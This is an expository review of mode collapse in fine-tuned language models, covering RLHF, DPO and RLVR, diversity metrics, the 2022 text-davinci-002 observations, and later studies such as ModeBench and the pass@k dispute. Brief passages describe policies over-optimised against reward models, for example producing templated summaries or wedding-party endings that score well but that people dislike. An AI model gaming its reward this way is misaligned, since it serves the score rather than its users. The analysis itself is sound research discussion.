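# Mode collapse in preference-tuned language models, and whether too little exploration explains it

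## Preference fine-tuning and the measures of narrowing

Mode collapse occurs when a language model's answers to a prompt concentrate on one or a few kinds, although other acceptable kinds exist. It is common in models that developers have fine-tuned to serve as assistants. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o, a chat model from OpenAI, for a random whole number between 1 and 10 in 200 separate calls. It answered 7 in 97% of them. For numbers between 1 and 100, it answered 42 in 78% of calls, and when the prompt ruled out 42, its most common answer was 37, in 52% of calls.

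A favourite number does no harm, but the same concentration appears in creative writing and brainstorming, and on a hard problem it can make the model keep trying one failing approach. How much of this does fine-tuning cause, and how? One explanation is that training reinforces only what the model already samples, so training never reaches better answers that the model rarely produces. In rival explanations, the cause is the training objective itself, the raters and reward signals that score the answers, or the stages of training in which the model samples nothing.

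### The training stages

Much of the argument depends on whether, at each training stage, the model learns from responses it has just sampled itself (on-policy learning) or from text produced elsewhere.

Developers first pretrain a network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. The text is fixed, and the model samples nothing during this stage. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?", to which a base model might add "What is the capital of Germany?"

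Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the same next-token training but uses example prompts with good responses, and only the response tokens count towards the loss. The openly documented Tülu 3 recipe used about a million such examples, most of them generated by other models. The model being trained still samples nothing and learns to give higher probability to responses from other sources.

The next step is to build a reward model, using responses sampled from the assistant but not yet training it. In the formal account in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023), developers draw responses from the model, collect human judgements of them, and fit a second network to those judgements. The judgements are usually choices between two responses. The standard reward model gives each response a score r. It assumes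 that the probability that a rater prefers response 1 to response 2 depends only on the difference between their scores and equals σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then uses those scores. At this point it helps to think of the model as a policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The policy samples several responses, or rollouts, for each training prompt, the reward model scores them, and a policy-gradient method adjusts the weights θ. For a whole response y to a prompt x, the core of the update is

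Δθ ∝ Ψ · ∇ log π(y | x)

Here ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction to move the weights to make y more likely, and Ψ measures how good y was, usually relative to the average response to the same prompt. Responses that beat the average become more likely and the rest become less likely. The best-known algorithms, PPO and GRPO, differ mainly in how they estimate Ψ and how they keep each step small. In both, y is a response that the policy has recently sampled. The exploration explanation starts from the fact that a response the policy never samples has no term in the update, although its probability can still shift as a side effect of other changes.

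Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same goal without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It takes gradient steps directly on stored pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The model generates no responses during training. Developers may have sampled the pairs from the same model beforehand, but the set stays fixed as the model changes.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) goes back to on-policy sampling and replaces the reward model with a program that checks whether the answer is correct. The model samples many answers to each question, and the algorithm updates it towards the correct ones, sometimes going over the same questions hundreds of times. As Lambert points out, a question that the model solves 0% or 100% of the time gives no gradient, because every answer then gets the average reward. Many teams therefore keep only questions that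 the starting model solves 20–80% of the time. Much of the clearest evidence about hard prompts comes from RLVR, because the checker makes failure unambiguous. But RLVR is not preference training, so applying any of its results to RLHF needs a separate argument.

### The KL-penalised objective

A reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement, and a policy that chases its score without limit ends up with responses that score well and that people dislike. So RLHF normally maximises the reward minus a penalty:

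max over π of E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

The prompt x comes from the training set, y is a response sampled from the policy π, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. E means the average over prompts and sampled responses. The reference model π_ref is usually a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from that copy. It is the average of log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) over responses sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy puts more probability on responses that are unlikely under the reference model. Developers choose β, and a larger value keeps the policy closer to the reference model, which limits how much it can change to increase reward.

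This penalty can be too weak to prevent collapse. Suppose the reference model spreads its probability evenly over five answers and the policy moves all of it onto one. The divergence is log 5, about 1.6, so with β at 0.1 the penalty is 0.16. If the chosen answer's reward is more than 0.16 above the average of the five, total collapse scores higher than leaving the distribution unchanged. The policy that maximises reward minus penalty has an exact formula, and the argument that the objective causes collapse relies on it. Many RLVR runs drop the penalty altogether, because a program that checks answers is harder to exploit than a reward model.

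### Ten answers, measured several ways

Suppose a model gives these ten answers to the prompt "Write a metaphor about time":

1. Time is a river that never turns back.
2. The hours flow past us towards the sea.
3. We drift downstream and call it growing old.
4. Each day is a leaf on the current.
5. Nobody can dam the years as they pour by.
6. Yesterday lies upstream, beyond the reach of oars.
7. Minutes run like snowmelt through a valley.
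8. Life is a boat, and time the water under it.
9. Time is a thief who is never caught.
10. Time weaves our days into a single cloth.

Lexical measures look at wording. A common one is Distinct-n, which *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) defines as the number of different n-word sequences divided by the number of all such sequences. The ten answers contain 72 pairs of neighbouring words, 68 of them different, so Distinct-2 is 0.94. On this measure there is hardly any repetition. (The score also falls as answers get longer, because common words recur, so a fair comparison needs answers of similar length.)

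Sorted by content, eight of the ten answers compare time to flowing water, one to a thief and one to a weaver. Entropy measures how evenly the answers are spread across such groups. With shares p₁, p₂ and so on, it is H = −Σ p log p, which is highest when the shares are equal. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) uses a language model as judge to group equivalent answers, then computes the entropy over the groups. The entropy is 0 when all answers fall into one group and log M when each of M answers forms its own. For shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, it is 0.64 out of a possible 2.30.

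An entropy of 0.64 is hard to interpret, so researchers often convert entropy to an effective number of modes, exp(H). Here that is 1.9, so the ten answers are about as varied as a set split evenly between two ideas. Another version, 1/Σp², gives more weight to the most common kind of answer and comes out at 1.5. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (Żatuchin, 2026) applied this second formula to six commercial models asked for six numbers from 1 to 49. The effective number of different numbers used ranged from 9.9 to 18.0, whereas 95% of simulated fair draws scored above 46. With one phrasing, GPT-5.6 Luna returned the same six numbers in 48 of 50 calls. Żatuchin did not rule out that providers' servers were returning stored answers, which would make the output less varied regardless of training.

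Real data resemble the invented example. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, collected 750 answers to the same prompt from 15 models, and 80.5% of the answers used the river. The effective number of images was 6.2 over all answers but 1.9 over the 617 that offered a single metaphor. The difference came from a few models that tend to offer several metaphors in one answer. So even a count of ideas depends on which answers the researcher includes.

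Token entropy applies the same formula to the probabilities of the next token at each position, then averages over positions. It takes little extra computation, since the model computes those probabilities anyway, but it doesn't distinguish a choice of idea from a choice of synonym. A model that spreads its probability over "flow", "drift" and "pour" can have high token entropy even if every response is about the river. When the answer is a single token, the distribution over tokens is also the distribution over answers, so token probabilities are very informative. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between options with stated probabilities, the leading option was, on some tasks, more than a million times as likely as the runner-up. Temperature, the setting that flattens the distribution at sampling time, would have to be near 17 to turn such a gap into a 70/30 split, and the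 interface allows at most 2.

Embedding measures are meant to compare the content of answers without sorting them by hand. A separate network turns each answer into a vector, and the cosine similarity of two vectors is near 1 when the answers are close in meaning. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, sampled 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts and found an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Random pairs of responses to different prompts score 0.1 to 0.2, but Schaeffer and colleagues showed that comparing against these pairs exaggerates the convergence. Two responses to the same prompt typically have a similarity of about 0.7 even when they express quite different ideas, because they share a topic, length and tone. The pairs in the original study still passed 0.8 two to three times as often as these different-idea pairs, so some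 convergence remains after the correction.

The same problem affects the Vendi Score, which estimates an effective number of modes from all pairwise similarities. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) explains that the score is 1 when all outputs are identical and K when K outputs have nothing in common. Ten answers with ten different ideas would score only about 3.2 if each pair had a similarity of 0.7. Embedding scores are therefore better for comparing two models on the same prompts than for deciding whether either one has collapsed.

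For tasks with checkable answers, the usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. If each independent sample is correct with probability p, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For example, if one model solves each of two problems half the time, and another always solves the first but never the second, both have an average pass@1 of 50%. At k = 10, the first model reaches 99.9%, while the second stays at 50% because more samples never solve the second problem. A gap that opens as k grows is therefore a sign of narrowing that pass@1 cannot detect.

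### Which prompts, and when narrowing is the aim

Preference training is meant to cause some narrowing. Suppose a model gets a sum right in six of ten attempts and makes four different mistakes in the others. Its effective number of answers is 3.4. Training that brings it to ten correct answers lowers the figure to 1, but the only variety lost is the mistakes. A fall in raw diversity therefore proves little unless the measurement also accounts for quality. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) traces much of the convergence back to pretraining. It cites work by Shypula and colleagues in which preference-tuned models could do better than base and SFT models once quality was taken into account.

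The harm from narrowing depends on the prompt. Many prompts, such as requests for a metaphor, a slogan or a gift idea, have a wide range of good answers. On these prompts, a collapsed model loses acceptable answers without becoming more correct. Such prompts are common. When Jiang and colleagues filtered real queries to a chatbot, they ended up with 26,070 open-ended queries and 8,817 closed-ended ones.

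On other prompts, the model reaches the correct answer every time, but always by the same method. Accuracy is perfect, so the lost diversity is visible only in a count of the different methods among correct responses. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* measures this for code by comparing the structure of only the programs that pass their tests. RLVR does not train the model to recover a second method on such a prompt, because every rollout already earns full reward.

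On hard prompts, the model seldom or never samples a good response. Variety is useful here because a model that varies its attempts may eventually find one that works. When every rollout fails the check, RLVR has nothing to learn from, whereas RLHF still has a signal because the reward model ranks even bad responses. RLHF then makes the top-ranked response more likely, which may lead towards a good response or may just make the model converge on the bad response that looks best.

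## Repeated answers and fixed templates in fine-tuned models

The term "mode collapse" comes from work on generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image generator that often produced only a few kinds of picture. Janus, a pseudonymous writer then at the AI safety company Conjecture, extended the term to language models in *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022). The post compares davinci, an OpenAI base model, with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions. It is a collection of observations rather than a controlled study, and its first explanation of them turned out to be wrong.

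### The 2022 observations

text-davinci-002 gave nearly the same reply every time it was asked "are bugs real?", even at temperature 1, where sampling follows the model's own probabilities. The reply began by saying there is no one answer to the question and ended by leaving it to the individual. Most tokens had a very high probability, often above 99%. The question "are AIs real?" produced almost the same text.

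Janus first suspected that the model had overfitted to bland replies to controversial questions in its fine-tuning data, and that a strange question about bugs was similar enough to trigger one. A second case made this less convincing. Janus had the model write a story in the style of the message board 4chan, narrated by a lawyer working for LaMDA, a Google chatbot. In sample after sample, the narrator left just as the story was getting started. OpenAI's fine-tuning data is very unlikely to have contained many stories like that, so memorisation is an unlikely explanation for the ending.

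Random numbers are a cleaner example. When the prompt asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight lean towards 42. The fine-tuned model put far more on 97. Over a range of prompts, its top choice was usually 97, 33 or 42, with a probability of roughly 10% to 70%. When the prompt said the number came from a fair die, the model gave the highest number the most probability. It's hard to see why raters would have rewarded any of this. The fine-tuned model's ranking of the numbers also seemed mostly unrelated to davinci's. This counts against the simplest account of narrowing, in which fine-tuning exaggerates the base model's preferences, because that should have made 42 the top choice.

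The collapse also depended on the format of the prompt. When Janus had text-davinci-002 imitate a Python session, the model's random numbers were fairly evenly distributed, more so than davinci's. The same code worked much less well inside a chat.

Raising the temperature did not restore the variety, as it should have if fine-tuning had merely lowered the effective temperature. Several people had suggested that explanation to Janus. At a temperature of 1.4, the answers about bugs hardly changed. At 1.9, they still followed the template at first but soon broke down into nonsense. To see why, suppose the top token has a probability of 0.99, ten sensible alternatives share 0.009, and 50,000 nonsensical tokens share the last 0.001. A temperature of 2 replaces each probability with its square root and rescales. The sensible alternatives rise from 0.9% to 3.6%, while the nonsensical tokens rise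 from 0.1% to about 85%.

Janus also edited replies partway through and let the model continue at temperature 0, where it always takes the most probable token. One edit changed the opening sentence to force a different course. The model finished the altered sentence sensibly, then arrived at almost the same ending as before. After a larger edit, which inserted a remark about people who mistake shadows for substance, the model repeated the original last sentence word for word. In another case, though, the edit did change the ending, and the model concluded that bugs are probably real, still with high confidence. Janus called the recurring endings attractors, and did not find corresponding ones in the base model even at low temperature.

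The post also includes two examples from other people, both involving reinforcement learning against a reward model. In the first, OpenAI researchers deliberately over-trained a summariser against a reward model fitted to human judgements. Its summaries of advice-forum posts repeatedly followed one template, including misspellings such as "postponees" and "thoghtwise". The second is an anecdote from Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI. His team accidentally over-trained a model against a reward for positive sentiment, and every story it continued ended up at a wedding party. The transitions were mostly reasonable, but at least once the model inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding.

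The wedding parties are easier to explain than the number 97. The reward was highest for cheerful text, wedding parties are very cheerful, and nothing in the reward favoured a second kind of ending. Text-davinci-002 gave different fixed answers to different prompts, whereas the stories ended in a wedding party whatever the prompt, at least among the fiction prompts the team tried. Janus guessed that many local attractors merge into one as optimisation continues, but reported no experiment testing this.

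### The correction and the reply

The post's original title was *Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF*. Less than two weeks after publishing it, Janus added a correction saying that several credible sources had reported that OpenAI did not train text-davinci-002 with RLHF. OpenAI had instead fine-tuned it on samples that people rated highly. The bug template, the departing lawyer and the number 97 therefore came from a model trained by imitation, without on-policy reinforcement learning. The summariser and wedding party examples are still cases of RLHF.

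The correction shows that the observations don't depend on policy-gradient updates or a KL-penalised objective. Preference training in the broader sense could still be responsible, because raters selected the text that text-davinci-002 imitated. A set of highly rated samples also has the limitation central to the exploration explanation, since it can't contain an answer that no model or person produced.

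In *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023), other researchers at Conjecture tested text-davinci-003, a later model that OpenAI did train with RLHF, and found that the peak at 97 was gone. They also compared the next-token entropy of the base model, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 on four random-number prompts, two from the original post and two written as computer sessions. The base model did not have consistently higher entropy than the other two. Finally, they ran the lawyer story on the base model, davinci, at a temperature of 0.3. Someone left in six of ten completions, and three more completions became repetitive. This suggests that the premature exit was not specific to fine-tuned models, though such a low temperature narrows the output by itself.

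The researchers argued on theoretical grounds that RLHF normally includes a KL penalty, which ordinary fine-tuning lacks, and that a small divergence from the base model limits how far entropy can fall. They conceded that the constants in this bound may be too large for the bound to matter. The five-answer example in the previous section showed that this can happen with realistic settings.

Commenters pointed out more serious weaknesses. One noted that the comparison used davinci as the base model, although OpenAI had built both fine-tuned models on code-davinci-002. With the right base model, the researchers no longer had a case in which the base model's entropy was clearly the lowest. Another commenter objected to measuring next-token entropy, because it can look normal even when every story ends at a wedding. This commenter had also found text-davinci-003 much harder to steer than text-davinci-002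 when writing poetry. One of the researchers replied that they had tried using embeddings to compare whole completions, but had given up because similar completions had embeddings that were far apart.

The objection to token entropy does not apply to random numbers, so the reply shows that RLHF need not make a model favour one number on these prompts. It has little bearing on stories or poems, where the complaint about RLHF was strongest. The researchers also acknowledged that OpenAI's report on GPT-4, published after they wrote the post, showed lower entropy and worse calibration after RLHF.

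### The first controlled comparison

OpenAI published too little about its models to settle the matter. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, trained their own. They fine-tuned Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA base model to summarise Reddit posts, using about 120,000 posts with summaries. They fitted a reward model to about 64,000 human comparisons of summaries, then trained the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model further with PPO against that reward model, with a KL coefficient of 0.05. The SFT and RLHF models therefore shared a base model and a task, and differed only in the reinforcement learning.

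In a third condition, best-of-16, the SFT model wrote 16 summaries of each post and the reward model picked the highest-scoring one. This applies the reward model's preferences without changing the policy's weights, which helps separate the effect of the reward model from that of the training.

To measure diversity, the team drew 16 summaries for each of 500 posts at temperature 1. They scored each set for distinct word sequences (with a correction for length), for embedding distance, and for how often sentences contradicted or implied one another. The RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much less varied than the SFT model's on the first two measures, with no meaningful difference on the third. The same pattern held across five sizes of OPT, another family of base models.

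They then took one summary from each post and measured diversity across posts. The RLHF model again scored lower than the SFT model on the first two measures, but by a much smaller margin. As in the wedding party example, outputs grew more alike even when the inputs differed, but the effect was milder. Best-of-16 was at least as diverse as the SFT model here, so selecting outputs with the reward model does not by itself explain the drop. Kirk and colleagues did not report the best-of-16 condition for repeated summaries of a single post, where the main loss occurred.

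Raising the KL coefficient lowered performance, as expected, but it also lowered the diversity of outputs for a given post, even though it should have kept the policy closer to the more varied SFT model. This counts against the Conjecture reply's argument that the penalty protects variety, though the result comes from a single setup.

The study's diversity result has two limitations. First, it comes from summarisation. In early tests on models trained to follow general instructions, the team saw no meaningful difference between SFT and RLHF, and they suspected that their measures work poorly on long answers. Second, the measures count bad summaries as variety. GPT-4 judged the RLHF model's summaries better on average, so some of the lost diversity may have been poor summaries. Even so, the study was the first good evidence that the reinforcement-learning stage can itself narrow a model's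 output on a realistic task.

### Sameness within and between current models

By 2025, researchers were studying whether different models repeat one another as well as whether one model repeats itself. The similarity figures from Jiang and colleagues in the previous section measure repetition within one model. The team also tried to reduce this repetition with min-p sampling, which drops every token less likely than a set fraction of the top token's probability and so allows a much higher temperature without producing incoherent text. At a temperature of 2 and a fraction of 0.1, 61.2% of response pairs still had a similarity above 0.8.

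The invented example with a top token at 0.99 suggests why min-p doesn't help much. Min-p removes the 50,000 nonsensical tokens, but it also removes the ten sensible alternatives, because each is much less than a tenth as likely as the top token. This happens whether the cut comes before or after the temperature change. Schaeffer and colleagues also reanalyzed the human ratings and found no diversity benefit from min-p. Its failure is therefore weak evidence that variety can't be recovered at sampling time, and they found that rewording the prompt does raise measured diversity.

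Jiang and colleagues found average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 between responses from different models. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese developer, and GPT-4o, from an American one, reached 0.81, and their descriptions of the same range of iPhone cases shared whole phrases. Two models returned an identical motto for a self-help page, which is less surprising because both belonged to Alibaba's Qwen family. In another test, the researchers pooled 50 responses from each of 25 models. For each prompt, the 50 most similar responses came from about eight models on average.

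Responses with different ideas already score about 0.7, so only the upper end of the range between models points to shared ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the count of eight models would be one if the models were completely separate and about 22 if they were completely mixed, but nobody has measured what it would be for 25 independent and varied writers.

Schaeffer and colleagues also relabelled original responses from 43 of the models to the prompt for a metaphor involving time. Jiang and colleagues had described two clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. The river appeared in 90.2% of the responses and weaving in 3.3%, with a long tail of rarer images, so the responses were more concentrated than two clusters would imply. But convergence was also unusually easy to find with time as the topic. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for metaphors on twelve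 topics, time was the least varied on both of their measures of repetition within a model.

It would help to know how often people choose the river, one of the oldest metaphors for time. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out through crowdsourcing, but they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions, so they did not use the submissions as a human baseline.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared embedding similarity with human judgments. Eight people rated 90 pairs of responses for similarity of meaning and of form. Embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.42 with the ratings of meaning, compared with 0.61 for a method that matches the responses sentence by sentence. Its correlation with the ratings of form was 0.14, which was not statistically significant. A list and an essay with the same content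 can therefore have nearly identical embeddings, even though a reader would see that they differ in form.

The team then collected 30 responses from each of 18 models to each of 279 open-ended prompts and computed 25 kinds of distance. For each kind they compared pairs from the same model, pairs from different models, and random pairs drawn across prompts and models:

N = (D_random − D_between) / (D_random − D_within)

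N is 1 if two models differ no more than one model differs from itself, and 0 if they differ as much as random pairs.

| Kind of distance | Same model | Different models | Random pairs | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of the whole response | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| Content, sentence by sentence | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.805 |
| Shared word sequences (BLEU) | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.341 |
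| Use of headers | 0.080 | 0.404 | 0.507 | 0.242 |
| Opening template | 0.068 | 0.324 | 0.357 | 0.115 |

Different models give similar content in different words and formats. The bottom row is the nearest modern counterpart of the bug template. Each model is very consistent in its use of stock openings, but this habit differs almost as much between models as between random pairs. The third row suggests that repetition today is rarely verbatim, since even one model's answers to the same prompt share few word sequences.

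Qiu and colleagues also followed five families of open-weight models from 2024 to 2026. Distances within a model fell on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, so the models were repeating themselves more. Distances between models rose on 14 of 21, but the two measures of content moved in opposite directions. Embedding distance between models fell by 10.0%, which alone would suggest that the models were converging, while sentence-level distance rose by 9.6%.

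### Factual claims and web search

Variety matters in knowledge tasks as well as in open-ended writing, because there may be hundreds of true things to report. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) found that when many answers are valid, leading models often return the same small, standard subset.

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) measured this on a much larger scale in *What and Whose Knowledge?*. They gave 27 models 200 differently worded requests on each of 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop. Each model answered each request once from memory and once with retrieved web pages in its prompt. A language model split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims, and a second model grouped claims that implied each other. The researchers then trimmed the models' samples to the same estimated completeness and computed the effective number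 of claims, exp(H).

The most varied model, GPT-5, averaged 2,621 effective claims per topic. The top 40 Google results averaged 3,110, which is 18.7% more. The true gap is probably larger, because there were often too few search results to match the completeness of the models' samples. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) reports that GPT-5 is at least 18.7% less varied than Google, but the correct figure based on the study's averages is 15.7%.

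Wright and colleagues also found that newer models were generally more varied than older ones of similar size, except for Qwen. Retrieved web pages added a great deal of variety. Larger models were less varied than smaller ones, perhaps because they memorise more.

Wright and colleagues found a rise in variety, while Qiu and colleagues found that models increasingly repeat themselves, but the two studies measured different things. The 1.7 million responses in the first study work out at one per wording, topic, model and setting, so it measured how much an answer changes when the request changes. Qiu and colleagues sent the same prompt 30 times. A model can become more sensitive to wording and still give a more predictable answer to any one wording, and only that increase in predictability is mode collapse as defined here. The models Wright and colleagues tested also come from a different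 period, late 2022 to 2025.

### Inferring a cause from finished models

Most of this recent evidence compares finished models, which differ in pretraining text, size, fine-tuning data and reward signals all at once. Jiang and colleagues do not settle on a cause but list pretraining data, alignment and contamination among the possibilities. Qiu and colleagues warn that they cannot attribute their trends over time to any single factor, because size and architecture changed between releases. They also examined two openly documented training pipelines stage by stage and found that many of the distinctive conventions were already pronounced after SFT. The Copenhagen study included no base models, so the gap it found between chatbots and search might have existed before any fine-tuning.

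Agreement between models is particularly hard to interpret. If reinforcement learning amplifies whatever a model already samples most, models with similar pretraining text will end up with the same answers. The same would happen if raters everywhere liked the same things, or if developers fine-tuned on one another's outputs. Models could also agree without any narrowing from fine-tuning, if the river is by far the most common metaphor for time in human writing.

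Comparisons of models before and after a training step are more informative. The Kempner Institute's *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* describes one such comparison, which found less variety among aligned models than non-aligned ones on tasks such as associating words with colours. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* separates the training steps and reports that SFT and reward-based training affect token-level diversity and the diversity of whole outputs differently. This is consistent with the complaint that next-token entropy can miss repeated content such as the wedding parties.

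Even the cleanest of these comparisons, by Kirk and colleagues, changes several things at once. Moving from SFT to RLHF adds on-policy sampling, a reward model and a KL-penalised objective, and each of these appears in a different explanation of the collapse. Their best-of-16 condition partly controls for the reward model. But they did not include the condition needed to test the exploration explanation, in which the reward and objective stay the same and only the amount of exploration increases.

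## What fine-tuned models do on hard prompts

A model that keeps giving one answer may be repeating a correct solution or the same mistake. Nearly all the evidence on both cases comes from studies of RLVR or of finished commercial models, whose developers combine several kinds of training.

### Problems solved in only one way

In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) introduced ModeBench, a set of problems, each with several correct solutions. The program that checks an answer also identifies which solution it is, so the measurement needs no embeddings or language model judge.

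| Domain | Task | Correct answers count as the same solution if they have | Known solutions per problem (average, Level 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | Fill in missing colours so that no two linked points match | the same colours throughout | 6.3 |
| Countdown | Combine given numbers to reach a target | the same calculation, apart from swaps such as 3 + 6 for 6 + 3 | 4.5 |
| Python factors | Write a one-line function that returns a divisor of each of four numbers | the same four divisors | 229 |
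| MathIR | Solve an equation by choosing steps from a menu | the same intermediate equations | 5 |
| PantryPlan | Choose ingredients that meet dietary limits | the same set of ingredients | 18.2 |

In one Countdown problem, the goal is to make 18 from the numbers 3, 6 and 9. 3 + 6 + 9 and 6 × 9 ÷ 3 are different solutions, while 6 + 3 + 9 repeats the first.

The team measures variety with pairwise correct-mode diversity (PCMD), the probability that two randomly chosen correct answers to the same problem use different solutions. It equals 1 − Σq², where each q is one solution's share of the correct answers. If a graph has six valid colourings, and a model gives one of them in 90% of its correct answers and a second in the other 10%, PCMD is 1 − (0.81 + 0.01) = 0.18. An even spread over all six would give 0.83. The effective number of solutions is 1/(1 − PCMD), which is 1.2 for this model.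 PCMD counts only correct answers, so varied mistakes can't raise it.

d'Aliberti and colleagues sent each problem eight times to seven leading models. In the four domains other than Python, every model solved at least 97.5% of the problems at each level tested. Average PCMD ranged from 0.14 for Claude Opus 5 to 0.32 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, or about 1.2 to 1.5 effective solutions. The most extreme case with perfect accuracy was GPT-5.6 Sol on the hardest graph problems it received. All 1,024 of its answers were correct, and 95.1% of the pairs of answers to the same problem were identical. An even spread over the valid colourings would have made about 19% of pairs identical.

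ModeBench has five difficulty levels, and the team tested these seven models on the first three. Harder graph problems have more missing colours, for example, but the checker and the definition of a solution stay the same. All seven models had a lower PCMD at Level 3 than at Level 1, with GPT-5.4 falling from 0.34 to 0.22, but DeepSeek V4 Pro and both Claude models became more varied at Level 2 before narrowing. The levels also differ in their mix of problems and in the guidance the prompts give, so difficulty may not be the whole cause. In the Olmo 3 models, outputs narrowed more on the easier tasks. Also, an elaborate problem isn't a hard prompt for a model that solves it almost every time.

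Drawing more samples recovered few of the missing solutions. The team drew 512 answers from GPT-5.6 Sol to each of 32 problems per domain and level. On graph colouring, the model found an average of 2.5, 2.6 and 1.7 solutions at the three levels. On Python factors, it found 3.8, 1.4 and 1.3, out of more than 200 at every level. On PantryPlan, it found roughly five to seven out of 16 or 17, and the count was still rising slowly at 512 samples. On MathIR, part of the concentration came from a hint in the prompt about the order of operations. With neutral wording, eight correct answers from GPT-5.6 Sol contained about 0.9 more solutions on average at Levels 2 and 3, where it had previously found barely more than one.

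To isolate the effect of RLVR, the team trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, with three RLVR algorithms in each of the five domains. PCMD fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. In the Python domain, the model began by solving 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way, and after training with one algorithm it did so for as few as 22. PCMD covers only problems with at least two correct answers, and that set can change as accuracy rises, so some of the difference may come from the choice of problems. The Python count doesn't have this weakness. (The paper also proposes a remedy, which keeps training the model on one stored example of each solution it has found.)

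In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) looked for the point in an answer where the alternatives disappear. They trained a Qwen model of the same size on Countdown with PPO and a checker, and used a solver to list every valid solution to 150 test problems. Between steps 50 and 275, the model's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 5% to 29%, while the share of valid solutions that appeared in 320 samples fell from 34% to 11%.

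The researchers then gave the model the first number and operator of a solution that it seldom tried. With this help, the trained model completed such solutions 21% of the time, compared with 2% when it had to choose the opening itself. At step 50, the model completed them 11% of the time with the same help. Training had therefore made the model less likely to start these solutions, even though it had become better at finishing them.

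Whether the final model lost coverage depends on which checkpoint it is compared with. The base model covered only 10% of the solutions, and fewer than 3% of its answers were in a valid format, so the final model had lost nothing overall compared with it. But coverage had fallen by two-thirds since step 50, and the share of problems the model solved at least once in 256 attempts had dropped from 60% to 39%.

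### The dispute over pass@k

Since Yue, Chen and colleagues published *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* in 2025, researchers have disputed whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) generally makes a model unable to solve some problems it could solve before. The paper compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better when k, the number of attempts allowed per problem, was small. As k grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9% ahead of its trained counterpart at k = 128.

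Two hypothetical problems illustrate how the curves can cross. On the first, training raises the success rate from 30% to 90%. Pass@1 rises by 60 points, but pass@256 barely changes because the base model was already almost certain to succeed at least once in 256 attempts. On the second, training lowers the success rate from 1% to zero, which reduces pass@1 by only one point but pass@256 by 92 points.

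A base model given hundreds of attempts may reach the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Of the 25 problems the base model had solved, 24 had at least one correct answer supported by valid reasoning. Base models also overtook fine-tuned ones on programming problems as the number of attempts grew, and programs are very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance.

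Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes existing solutions more frequent without adding new ones. On one competition benchmark, the base model solved nearly all the problems that the trained model solved. The base model also gave high probability to the trained model's reasoning, though they checked this on only two problems. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports the same conclusion on easier problems. It examined 29 GSM8K problems that a base model got wrong with its most probable answer but got right after reinforcement learning. The base model solved all 29 within 64 samples.

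When Yue and colleagues increased the rollouts per problem from 8 to 32 during training, pass@k improved slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained one. Adding a KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. In Kirk and colleagues' summarisation study, a stronger KL penalty also failed to preserve variety.

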